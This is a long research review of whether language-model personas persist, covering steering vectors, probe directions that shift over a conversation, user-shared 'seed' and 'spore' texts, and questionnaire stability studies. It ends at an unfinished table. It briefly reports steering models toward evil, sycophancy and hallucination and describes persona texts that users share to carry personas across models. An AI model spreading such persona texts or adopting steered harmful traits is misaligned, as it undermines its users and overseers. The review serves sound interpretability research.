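The score that Ko and Geiping use to show that these areas are separate is much less convincing. For models A and B, it divides the average squared distance between their final replies by W_A, the average squared distance of A's final replies from their own centre. They take any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two sets of points is always

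W_A + W_B + D²,

where D is the distance between the two centres. The score is therefore

1 + W_B/W_A + D²/W_A,

which exceeds 1 whatever the models do. Two models with identical sets of final replies would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that against their nearest neighbour, and the highest score was 4.08, for Gemini Flash. The plots and the repeated runs are better evidence that each model has its own area.

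Debates between different models usually brought their final replies closer together. The distance between two models' final replies was on average 23.6% smaller than when each model debated itself. It was 68% smaller for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but slightly larger for Grok and Gemini Flash.

To find out which model had moved, Ko and Geiping measured how far A's final reply had shifted towards B's:

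α = (m − a) · (b − a) / ‖b − a‖².

Here a and b are the models' final replies when each debates itself, and m is A's final reply when it debates B. A value of 0 means A did not move towards B, and 1 means it moved all the way. The average was 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.266 for Claude Haiku.

This measure tends to come out positive even without influence, because a appears in both factors of the product. Suppose m is another run of A debating itself. If the squared distance between the models' average final replies is 1 and repeated runs of each model vary around their average with a variance of 0.5, the expected value of α is roughly 0.5/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.25. Haiku's 0.266 could then be mostly noise. Differences between two partners are more reliable, since the bias is equal for both if their runs vary equally. Haiku pulled every partner more than the partner pulled it, although the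 difference was tiny with Qwen 3.5.

These debates provide some evidence for Beckmann and Butlin's first condition, since conversations on different topics ended in an area typical of the model. They provide less evidence about resistance, because a partner model influences the model throughout a debate, and the experiment didn't remove the partner to see whether the model would return to its own area. A further experiment could switch from a mixed debate to a debate between copies of the model halfway through and see where it ended.

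Manner seems to recur in these areas more than opinion does. Another model rated the replies for several traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Haiku scored 0.331 for commenting on the conversation itself, while the next-highest model scored 0.116. Haiku's partners also did this more when debating Haiku than when debating themselves. Opinions didn't follow one pattern. Several models moved towards neutral positions, while Grok's two sides came to resemble each other in the embeddings but continued to disagree.

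## Whether a persona can be captured in a single internal state

If a persona were a single hidden state, or a single vector added to the model's current state, someone with access to the model could save it and reuse it in a new chat without the original prompt. Vasilenko tried something like this for YAR by adding one vector at one layer, which raised the score by at most two marks out of 25. More careful experiments show how much of a prompt's effect a single vector can reproduce.

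### Separating the persona from the task

Many persona prompts combine a persona and a task in the form "As X, do Y". The single-author preprint *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) tests whether a model simply adds the effects of the two. It compares four prompts for each combination of persona and task. One contains both, such as Warren Buffett and a request to comment on universal basic income. The others replace the persona with "a thoughtful person", the task with a request for advice on a difficult decision, or both.

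Let h₁₁ be the last-token state at some layer for the full prompt, h₁₀ the state with only the persona, h₀₁ with only the task, and h₀₀ with neither. The persona effect is h₁₀ − h₀₀ and the task effect is h₀₁ − h₀₀. If the two effects add up, then

h₁₁ ≈ h₀₀ + (h₁₀ − h₀₀) + (h₀₁ − h₀₀) = h₁₀ + h₀₁ − h₀₀.

Xu ran the full prompt, replaced the real state with this sum at one layer, and let the remaining layers run. He then measured the KL divergence between the altered and unaltered next-token probabilities over the first ten tokens of the original reply.

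In Gemma 2 2B, the median divergence across 12 combinations of short personas and tasks was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. Across 48 combinations with longer personas, such as a litigator with 20 years of appellate cases, the median was 0.072 at layer 10 and 0.229 at layer 14. The sum also worked well at the first two tokens of the reply. The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

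The tiny divergences in the early layers are weaker evidence than they look. As with Liu and Chu's templates that end in "Answer:", the last-token state before the first layer is the same with or without the persona. So h₁₀ equals h₀₀, h₁₁ equals h₀₁, and the sum is exact for any persona. A few layers later, the last-token state probably still contains little information from the persona text, but later layers can attend to all of it.

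Layer 14 is a better test. With the longer personas, the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects had a median cosine of 0.818, an angle of about 35 degrees. The part that the sum misses must therefore have at least 57% (sin 35°) of the combined effect's length. The divergence was still only 0.229, so either much of the missing part had little effect on the later layers, or those layers recovered the necessary information from the persona text.

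Another of Xu's experiments suggests that they can recover it. Gemma generated an 80-token reply for each of 24 combinations, and Xu checked whether each reply contained at least one word typical of the persona, such as "redundancy" for an engineer or "symptoms" for a doctor.

| Condition | Replies with a typical word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, unaltered | 16 of 24 |
| Sum inserted at layer 14 | 14 of 24 |
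| Persona effect subtracted at layer 14 | 15 of 24 |
| Persona text deleted from the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona effect did no more harm than inserting the sum, so this test can't show that the sum contributed anything, though Xu takes the second row as confirmation that the sum preserves the persona. The test does show that the persona mostly affected the reply in some other way.

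### Taking the persona text away

A saved state would have to work without the persona text, so Xu gave Gemma the "thoughtful person" version of each task and inserted a state at the last token of the prompt. With nothing inserted, the median divergence from the persona's reply was 3.05. Inserting the sum at layer 14 reduced it to 2.84, and inserting the real state from the full prompt reduced it to 2.64. Inserting sums at three layers gave 2.81, and inserting them at nine layers gave 3.01.

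The real state closed only 13% of the gap, so errors in the sum can't be the main problem. More likely, most of the gap remains because the last prompt token directly produces only the first of the ten output tokens. If the gap were equally large at every token, correcting only the first would close 10% of it.

Xu concludes that a persona's influence on a longer reply comes from the whole prompt and its KV cache. He reached this conclusion partly by elimination, since he didn't edit the cache. But it fits Beckmann and Butlin's experiment, in which editing the cache changed how Qwen described itself. Saving the whole cache would preserve the persona, but a cache is just the processed prompt in a much larger form that only the same model can use.

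### A push at every token

Stored vectors can replace some persona prompts if they are applied throughout the reply. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a prompt changes the hidden states at each token. They had a model reply under an instruction to show some trait, ran the same reply through the model without the instruction, and subtracted the second set of hidden states from the first. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic greatly changed the hidden states of some tokens and barely affected others.

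They then trained a replacement for the instruction, which changes each hidden state h by

h ← h + α λ(h) z.

Here z is a direction for the trait, α sets the overall strength, and λ(h) is a strength that a small probe computes from the state. Training used up to 1,000 prompted replies per trait to adjust z and the probe so that the steered states matched the prompted ones. For comparison, Heyman and Vandeputte tested fixed vectors, which have the same strength at every token.

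The table gives average scores out of 100 for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Language models judged the replies, and all the scores are for replies as coherent as the prompted ones.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Fixed vector at one layer (difference of averages) | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector at one layer, varying strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
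| Trained vectors at all layers, fixed strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors at all layers, varying strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The simplest method, in the second row, is close to what Vasilenko used and did far worse than the prompt. Steering at every layer matched or beat the prompt in most cases, even with a fixed strength. Steering at a single layer could also score high, between 83 and 99 with the varying strength, but only when the steering was stronger, which made the replies less coherent.

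These results are compatible with Xu's. He changed the state of one token before the reply, while Heyman and Vandeputte changed the state of every token in the question and the reply. The traits they studied are also much simpler than a character with a history, a profession and a manner of speaking. The same method did worse on some formatting instructions, which Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of the time when they were in the prompt and at most 71.9% of the time when vectors replaced them. For several kinds of instruction, training barely brought the steered states closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that those instructions don't act along a single direction.

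Heyman and Vandeputte also compared five instructions for the same trait. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, the trained replacement matched an instruction's effect on the hidden states more closely than another instruction for the same trait did. This is partly because training on all five would bring the replacement closer to their average effect. If the five effects vary independently around an average, each is about √2 times further from another than from the average. The result still shows that instructions for the same trait can change a model's hidden states in noticeably different ways.

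### From one prompt's states to another's

A prompt may also move the states for different texts by different amounts. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) looked for a single rule that converts the states under one prompt into the states under another. For example, they gave models 1,920 short stories, first with the question "What topic is this text about?" and then with "What emotion does this text express?" They recorded the last-token state for each story under each question and fitted five kinds of map from the first set of states to the second.

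| Kind of map | New state for an old state x | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | Moves every state by the same amount |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Turns or reflects the whole cloud of states and resizes it |
| Axis-wise scaling | b + (x − a)QD | Stretches each rotated axis by its own factor |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Mixes the coordinates in any linear way |
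| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Bends the cloud, using a small neural network g |

The study covered three language models, three vision-language models and six sets of texts or images. To measure how well a map worked, Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested it on items they hadn't used for fitting, and computed

R² = 1 − (squared error of the map)/(squared distance between the two sets of states).

Translation accounted for the largest share of the change. This supports the idea that changing a prompt mainly adds one displacement, but the measure favours translation when all the states move together. If every story's state moves by 10 in a shared direction and by 3 in its own direction, perpendicular to the shared one, translation explains 100/109, or 92%, of the change. The remaining 8% could contain everything that distinguishes a sad story from a happy one. Translation also leaves the distances between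 stories unchanged, so it can't regroup them by emotion. The affine map was the first to nearly reproduce the new grouping.

The researchers showed photographs to LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a vision-language model, and asked it for the capital of France. At one layer, they replaced the model's last-token state with a mapped version meant to match its state for the question "How many people are in this image?" In the examples they give, translation, which adds a fixed displacement, changed the answer from "Paris" to "two" whatever the photograph showed. The richer maps gave different numbers for different photographs, mostly matching those produced by inserting the real state for the counting question. So translation was enough to change the kind of answer, but not to get the number right.

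Replacing one state worked much better here than in Xu's experiment, probably because the answer was a single word. The photograph was also still in the context, whereas Xu had removed the persona text.

### Maps fitted to reworded prompts

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested whether their maps depended on the exact wording of the second question. They wrote three paraphrases of it, fitted maps from the first question's states to each paraphrase's states, and checked how well these maps predicted the states under the original wording. They did this with emotional stories in Llama 3 8B Instruct and with pictures in different artistic styles in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, so the test covered only six paraphrases, three per model.

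In Llama, maps fitted to paraphrases did almost as well as those fitted to the original question, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA, the paraphrase maps came close only in the deeper layers. In the Llama test, the starting question about topic shares several words with the target question about emotion, so the paraphrases' success is unlikely to come from shared wording alone.

Even when R² is high, the remaining error could change the answer. For example, if the states for the two questions are 10 apart and the predicted state misses by 3, R² is 0.91. The researchers didn't test the replies in this experiment. They also asked about emotion and style in existing material, rather than asking a model to adopt a persona.

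A saved displacement may also depend on the texts it came from. When the researchers fitted maps in Llama on the emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles, translation explained much less of the change in the deeper layers. Maps fitted on the passages worked better on the stories.

### Instructions and examples for the same task

Paraphrases resemble each other, so a stricter test for a common internal representation is to specify the same task in two completely different ways. For example, one prompt can instruct a model to name a country's capital, while another shows it "Japan: Tokyo" and "Chile: Santiago" and lets it infer the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared instructions and examples using function vectors, which are single vectors that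 make a model perform a task.

To build a task vector, researchers recorded each attention head's average output at the last token of prompts that the model answered correctly. They inserted each average into a prompt that was uninformative about the task and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The vector is the sum of the averages from the 20 heads that raised it most. In the best models, a vector built from instructions and added a third of the way up the model raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%, with no instruction in the prompt. Adding a single vector can therefore be enough for a simple task with a short answer.

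However, instructions and examples mostly relied on different heads. Their top 20 heads had only seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. These models have 672 and 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. The overlap is well above chance, but much too small to suggest a common mechanism. Using both vectors together worked better than using either alone, although adding one vector twice sometimes helped about as much. Davidson and colleagues note that their method didn't find a common representation, but that this doesn't prove none exists.

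In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a candidate by choosing heads differently, using the logit lens to look for those whose output describes the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head's output decoded to "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list of countries and capitals that never mentions "cities". On average across 17 tasks, 73% of such heads were shared between instructions and examples. The criterion was lenient, since a head qualified if a suitable word was among its top ten for at least 10% of prompts.

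These heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Failed prompts activated fewer of them, and more weakly, than successful ones did. Strengthening the heads' output repaired some of the failures. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute part of prompt sensitivity to how strongly each wording activates the same heads, so two wordings can share a representation of the task and still get different answers.

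A task representation may also exist for only part of a conversation. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that models form transferable representations "just-in-time" rather than steadily refining one overall task state as they read examples. A state saved at another token would miss a representation that exists only briefly. None of these experiments used personas, and Davidson and colleagues list role prompts among the kinds of prompt for which a task representation could be difficult to identify.

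### A direction that changes what it stands for

Saving an internal state is useful only if its coordinates still mean the same thing when someone restores it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer, read the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No", and trained a linear probe to recognise the factual answers.

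A probe like this might track the answer the model is expected to give instead of the true one. When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers, the output of an early version of the probe reversed. For the main experiments, they therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe would have to identify factual answers with or without that instruction.

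Then they replayed a conversation in which a model comes to describe itself as conscious. One test question was "Do you experience qualia?", meaning subjective experiences. At the start, the state for "No" was further towards the factual side than the state for "Yes", but by the end the order had reversed. The researchers count "No" as the factual answer, which some philosophers would dispute. The probe's readings for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed largely the same.

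A conversation about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions, had a similar effect. Gemma's accuracy on questions about the topic fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the probe's readings also reversed when the researchers reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

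The changes seem to follow the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung as the speaker changed. Two science-fiction stories, one about a language model gaining consciousness and the other about a civilisation inside the sun, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence of role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model believes. Alternatively, the direction may represent what the current character would assert, which usually matches the facts in a fresh conversation. What it represents would then stay constant, and the label "factual" would be wrong.

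### Why the same coordinates can produce different behaviour

Steering gives more direct evidence that context can change what a direction does. Lampinen and colleagues found another direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the answer would be "Yes" or "No". In a fresh context, pushing the state along this direction made "Yes" more likely for the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same push made "No" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely, so long conversations don't always cause this reversal. Because this experiment used a different direction and token from the main experiments, it doesn't show that their factual direction causes the model's answers.

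The reversal is possible because later layers combine a coordinate with other information. For example, suppose x is the state's position along a direction, and the score for "Yes" is r times x, where r is 1 in a fresh conversation and −1 after a long role-play. At x = 2, the score is 2 in the fresh conversation and −2 after the role-play. Increasing x to 3 makes "Yes" more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. Someone who saved only x = 2 from one conversation and restored it exactly in the other could therefore get the opposite answer.

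The missing value r could be in another part of the same hidden state, in which case saving the whole vector would preserve it. It could also be in the cached states of earlier messages, which a single vector leaves out. This matters most to someone who wants to save a persona that developed over a conversation. The same position on the Assistant Axis could have a different effect at the tenth message than in a fresh context without the previous nine messages.

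## Rebuilding a persona or style in a fresh conversation

Some chatbot users say they can bring back a persona from earlier conversations by pasting a short text into a new chat. Within a few messages, they report, the model takes on the character's name, manner and preoccupations. A common geometric explanation is that the text returns the model to the same region of its latent space, or the same "attractor basin", where it produces the same character.

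### What people report

Gustafson's self-published paper *Reconstructive Persistence in Stateless Language Models* states this claim in detail. Gustafson defines "reconstructive persistence" as the return of a recognisable mix of rhetoric, symbols and responses to correction across fresh sessions, accounts and different models. Gustafson argues that the user's distinctive way of prompting and correcting acts as a temporary adapter that steers each new conversation into the same pattern. This requires no change to the weights and no record of earlier conversations.

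The paper draws on one user's archive of conversations and describes how to test the claim, but reports no test results. Its "attractor" is a pattern in the model's replies, and an outside encoder would turn those replies into vectors. Only a replication on open-weight models would examine hidden states.

One planned measure, the contraction ratio, tracks whether the distances between replies shrink from turn to turn when several conversations start from differently worded versions of the same opening. From the archive, Gustafson gives a rough exponent of −0.12. If it applies per turn, differences shrink to e^(−0.12), or 89%, of their original size after one turn and to e^(−0.48), or 62%, after four. That fits poorly with another observation from the archive, that conversations may converge within three or four turns.

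Even fast contraction wouldn't show that the model has a region of its own to return to. Suppose the position of each reply depended 30% on the previous reply and 70% on the user's latest message. Two conversations with the same messages would lose 70% of their remaining difference at every turn and converge on a position set by those messages. Another user's messages would make them converge just as fast somewhere else. Gustafson treats the user and the model as one coupled system, which allows for this, but then the user determines where the conversation settles.

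Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes texts that people share to rebuild a persona in a fresh conversation. Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and found two kinds of these texts. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a type of persona, often a mystical one preoccupied with spirals and its own awareness. "Spores" are collections of information that define a particular persona so that it can continue elsewhere. Most of the cases began with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in the spring of 2025.

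Lopez also tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5 and got a persona with the right feel "about half of the time". The report is useful because it includes failures, but Lopez doesn't say how many attempts there were, reports no control prompts, and judged the outputs knowing which text had been entered.

In the replies to *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, one user says that a "personality sigil" rebuilt the same persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, while OpenAI's reasoning models drifted away from it. Another says that about a paragraph of a persona's writing is enough for a second model to continue in character. A third asks whether the published examples followed a single prompt or days of conversation, which matters because a short text can't restore a persona that needs days of conversation.

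### Other ways for a persona to come back

The spore may simply describe the persona, and developers train chat models to follow descriptions. When Xu deleted the persona text from Gemma's prompts, the persona's typical words almost disappeared from the replies.

Reports of personas moving between models support this explanation. Gemini and Kimi have separate latent spaces with different coordinates, so they share no region for the persona to return to. Each might have its own corresponding region, but the user carries only the text from one model to the other.

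A text that looks like a secret key can still contain a description. Lopez gave several models a persona's message written in emojis and symbols, and told them only that it was meant for an AI. Most gave loosely similar readings, about minds that shouldn't be confined, though one version of Claude found no meaning in it. Lopez thinks the readings were similar because the emojis stand for the ideas they most resemble.

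This doesn't rule out the geometric explanation, because any text affects a reply only through the model's internal states. But the idea of a region is useful only if it predicts which texts will work. It should predict that a completely reworded text will succeed if it produces internal states close to the original's, and that even a text with nearly the same words will fail if it doesn't.

Stored memory is a second possible explanation. If a product remembers past chats or adds custom instructions, a new chat may not start with a fresh context. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to earlier conversations, and users credit this with helping their personas persist. Lopez doubts that the change started the wave, because cases had already surged at the start of April. It could still explain why a particular persona returned to a particular user. Gustafson accepts that researchers must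 rule out hidden account-level memory before anyone accepts a claim about models without memory.

People may also remember the successes and forget the failures. If a seed works half the time, someone who tries it up to three times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³) of seeing it work. Selection between users can be even stronger. If 1,000 people try a text that works 5% of the time, about 50 will have a success to post, and the other 950 will have little reason to post. The user also decides what counts as a match, and may recognise the persona from one familiar phrase while overlooking a changed opinion.

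Finally, the model may have a default style that almost any similar opening would bring out. One reply to Lopez compares the mystical texts to the output of a simple program that generates new-age prose. If the genre is that predictable, two users with unrelated seeds could get similar personas.

### The style a model has anyway

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, show how recognisable a default style can be. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 replies from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model, and it correctly identified which model had written 97.1% of the remaining replies, compared with 20% for guessing. The prompts were general requests from a public collection, not designed to call up a persona.

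Much of the style lies in the choice of words. A classifier still identified the model with 88.9% accuracy after punctuation was removed and the words were shuffled. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy. The sampling method had little effect on style. For Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier distinguished greedy decoding from ordinary sampling with only 59.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The style therefore comes back even though the random draws differ.

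To test whether anything besides wording identified the models, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite the replies and trained new classifiers on the results. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. Some trace of the source therefore survives rewriting, but because the new classifiers learned from rewritten replies, it may not be the trace that identified the originals. It could be which points a reply makes, in what order and in how much detail. Someone who recognises "the same voice" in new words may be responding to these habits.

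Each model has its own default style, so that style alone can't explain a persona that moves from one model to another. But the styles overlap. When Sun and colleagues trained the classifier without Grok's replies and then had it assign them to one of five other models, it assigned 82.8% to ChatGPT. The classifier had to choose one of the five, so ChatGPT was the nearest match but not necessarily a close one.

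The default can also change when the provider updates the model. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures traits such as formality and flattery in replies, found that default personalities were steadier in some model families than in others, and links this to users' complaints about changes in ChatGPT. But *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire stayed stable for about four months and across two versions. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, Lopez saw many users grieve as if they had lost a friend, even though guides to writing spores were circulating. Their grief suggests that a spore isn't always enough to restore a persona, though those users may never have saved one.

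### Assigned personas in fresh conversations

Controlled experiments can remove the effects of memory and selective reporting by running every prompt many times and keeping all the results. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played a person with high, moderate or low signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or had no persona. Each persona prompt had three versions: plain text, a reworded text in a different order, and a list of numerical ratings. Every combination ran in 50 separate conversations, leaving 3,473 after a few failures.

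In each conversation, the model described a typical workday and filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three of the seven models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro) then rated all the descriptions, including their own, without seeing the persona prompts. For a sample of 20 descriptions, their ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

| Persona | Own score: average (standard deviation) | Raters' score: average (standard deviation) |
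|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 (4.5) | 2.2 (1.8) |
| Low | 1.2 (1.5) | 0.4 (1.9) |
| Moderate | 18.5 (4.0) | 15.6 (3.8) |
| High | 29.0 (2.6) | 20.0 (2.7) |

The models returned to their assigned personas reliably. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the models' own scores, and variation between runs of the same set-up accounted for 6.8%. The first figure is high partly because the personas are so different. In the table, the variance is about 118 between personas and about 9 within them, so the personas' share is roughly 93%. If three personas had averaged 15, 18 and 21 with the same spread within each, the variance between them would be 6 and their share about 40%. The experiment therefore shows that a model can return to a broadly specified character, but it is weaker evidence on whether a model would return to one character rather than a similar one.

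The version of the prompt accounted for only 0.5% of the overall variance, but it had a larger effect on the moderate persona. For that persona, models gave themselves 21.1 with the plain text, 19.3 with the reworded text and 15.1 with the numerical ratings, and these differences account for about 40% of the persona's variance. They contribute little to the overall figure because the statistical model fits one effect per version across all personas, while the numerical version slightly raised the high persona's scores and lowered the moderate one's. Scores from the two prose versions were closer together, differing by 1.8 points for the moderate persona and 0.4 for the high one.

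A questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In the first row, models without a persona gave themselves almost 15 points, but the raters found hardly any signs of ADHD in what they wrote.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each with a neutral partner. Between turns 6 and 18, the models' self-reported scores changed by 0.2 points or less for every assigned persona, while the raters' score for the high persona fell from 17.5 to 14.0, more than the typical variation between fresh conversations. The self-reported scores may have stayed stable because the persona prompt was still in the context. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also point out that the topic may have drifted away from anything that would reveal ADHD, and that raters may judge longer texts differently.

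Simulated patients were also fairly consistent between conversations but tended to change within them. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models filled in an eating disorder questionnaire in 50 independent runs of each set-up. For five of six models, the standard deviation averaged 2% to 4% of the mean score, and 30% of question and set-up combinations produced the same score in all 50 runs. Over a longer conversation, the scores rose for four of five models. Both studies suggest that a persona is easier to restore at the start of a chat than to keep constant during one, though it changed differently in each study.

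The default character is also repeatable until the context changes. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured personality in five trials under neutral conditions and found very little variation. Describing a place or an event then changed the scores. The changes were limited in plain language models, but the conscientiousness score of AutoGen, a system that builds agents from such models, fell by nearly 20 points in several of the described places. A user who starts a new chat with the same persona text but a different situation may therefore get a somewhat different character.

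### Why some questionnaires find instability

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) found that reordering the questions in a personality test was enough to shift a model's scores considerably. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters were little more stable. The study used its PERSIST framework to collect more than two million responses from 25 open models with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters. It gave them standard personality questionnaires and versions adapted to language models, and varied the order and wording of the questions, the persona, the use of reasoning and the conversation history. An online summary, *PERSIST*, gives the number of models as 29 and mentions 250 question orders and 100 paraphrases. It also reports that reasoning and conversation history often made the scores less stable.

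Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues changed the persona prompt and repeated the runs but used one questionnaire, while Tosato and colleagues changed the questionnaire. If a model answers the questions one after another, each answer becomes context for the next, so reordering the questions changes the context for most of them. A score can therefore stay almost the same across repeated runs in one order but change in another. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that such measurements may be "prompt archaeology", meaning that they reflect whatever the wording of the test happens to trigger.

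For someone trying to restore a persona, the second kind of stability matters more, since real conversations don't repeat the same questions in the same order. The evidence varies by model. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to a repeated personality question 73% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen and 99% for Gemma. On reworded questions about values, people answered consistently about 85% of the time, and eight of the nine models always did. The ninth, Scout, repeated its answers to duplicate personality questions about 93% of the time but contradicted itself on 21% of questions about opposite traits, so a model can repeat its answers consistently without showing a coherent character.

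Earlier studies, which tested models that are now old, found them less steady than people. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) ran questionnaires 100 times on four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and found them more sensitive than people to the wording of the questions. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play fictional characters and real people, then measured their values after conversations on different topics. For every model, the ranking of the characters by their values was less stable than in human samples, although the Mixtral and Qwen models were more stable than Llama 2.

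### Which parts of a persona recur

Some parts of a persona return more often than others. The name and self-description are probably the most reliable, as long as the opening text supplies them. In *Stable Personas*, the models' self-ratings were at most 8 for the low persona and at least 21 for the high persona. Scores for the moderate persona ranged from 7 to 31, overlapping with both. None of these studies measures how often a name returns, and if the opening text contains the name, its return shows only that the model used that text.

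Judging by the raters' scores, tone comes back well at the start of a conversation, though the signs of ADHD they scored in a story about a workday are only partly a matter of tone. Sun and colleagues' results also raise the possibility that a familiar tone comes from the model and appears for anyone who uses it.

Broad attitudes recur fairly well but unevenly. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered survey questions three times as each of many respondents. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance due to differences between personas rather than to rerunning the same one, averaged 0.825. It was 0.947 for feeling personally responsible for reducing climate change and 0.645 for interest in politics.

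Detailed choices are the least reliable. In the same survey, all three answers were identical only 57.9% of the time. The correlation can still be high because moving one step along a scale changes the exact answer but hardly changes how a persona compares with others. The survey offered a fixed list of options, and open-ended choices can agree less often. If a persona has to invent a name for its boat and ten names are equally likely, two fresh runs will agree 10% of the time.

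However, some invented details, like the river in the metaphors for time, recur because nearly everyone gets them. A recurring detail is therefore good evidence that a persona has returned only if other personas on the same model rarely produce it.

### A test with 400 conversations

A decisive test would compare ten rewordings of a persona text with ten matched controls, running each in twenty fresh conversations. Before the first run, the researchers would list the persona's features, separating those stated in the original text from those that appeared only in earlier chats. The text might describe the character as a retired sailor, while in the earlier chats it also distrusted experts and ended its stories abruptly. The unstated features matter most, because the model could reproduce the stated ones just by following instructions.

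People would write the rewordings, keeping the original's content but reusing as few of its words as possible. Each rewording would have a control that matches its length, layout and genre and uses mostly the same words, but describes a different character. Vasilenko's comparison of identity documents lacked this control. Both groups run on the same model, so its default style can't explain a difference between them.

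All 400 conversations should use the same model version and temperature, through an interface without memory or custom instructions. The user's messages should also be identical and written in advance. They could ask who the character is, request practical help, ask for an opinion and leave a small choice open. Gustafson might object that a user's corrections are part of the signal, so a second round could add scripted corrections, as long as the controls receive them too.

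Someone else would then delete the opening texts, mask the names and shuffle the transcripts. The judges, including the person who knows the persona best, would read examples from the earlier chats and decide whether each transcript shows the same character. They would also rate self-description, tone, attitudes and detailed choices separately.

Let pᵢ be the share of rewording i's twenty transcripts that the judges identify as the persona, and qᵢ the share for its control. The main result is the average difference,

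D = (1/10) Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ).

If the persona text made no difference, each of the ten differences would be as likely to be negative as positive. Reversing their signs in every combination gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 results, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.001. Treating all 400 conversations as independent would give a much smaller, misleading p-value. If conversations from the same text had a correlation of 0.2, the average of all 400 would be only as precise as an average of 400/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 83, independent conversations.

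Twenty runs are enough to tell a text that nearly always works from one that works half the time. A text that works half the time would succeed between 6 and 14 times in about 96% of sets of 20 runs.

On an open-weight model, the researchers could also test the geometric claim by recording the hidden states just before the first reply. All twenty runs of one text start from the same states, apart from rounding, so the 400 conversations provide only twenty distinct starting points. Later hidden states would differ between runs, but they would already reflect the persona's own words and would predict identification for that reason alone.

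The exact text determines the entry point, so the internal position can't contain anything that the text lacks. It can still be a better guide than an outside measure of similarity. Let I be the identification rate, H the closeness of a text's hidden state to the original's after subtracting the average state, and T the similarity of the two texts according to a separate embedding model. What H predicts beyond T is the partial correlation,

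(r_HI − r_HT r_TI) / √((1 − r_HT²)(1 − r_TI²)).

For example, the correlations for Kwon and colleagues' smaller model were 0.89 for hidden-state similarity and 0.67 for text similarity. If the two kinds of similarity had a correlation of 0.7 with each other, a number made up for this example, the partial correlation for hidden-state similarity would be 0.79. The researchers should choose the layer using a different persona, so that they don't just report the layer that fits best.

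They should also calculate this among the rewordings alone, because H might only be separating rewordings from controls. With ten rewordings, a partial correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A further experiment could run 100 rewordings four times each, using another 400 conversations, which would lower that threshold to about 0.20.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
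|---|---|
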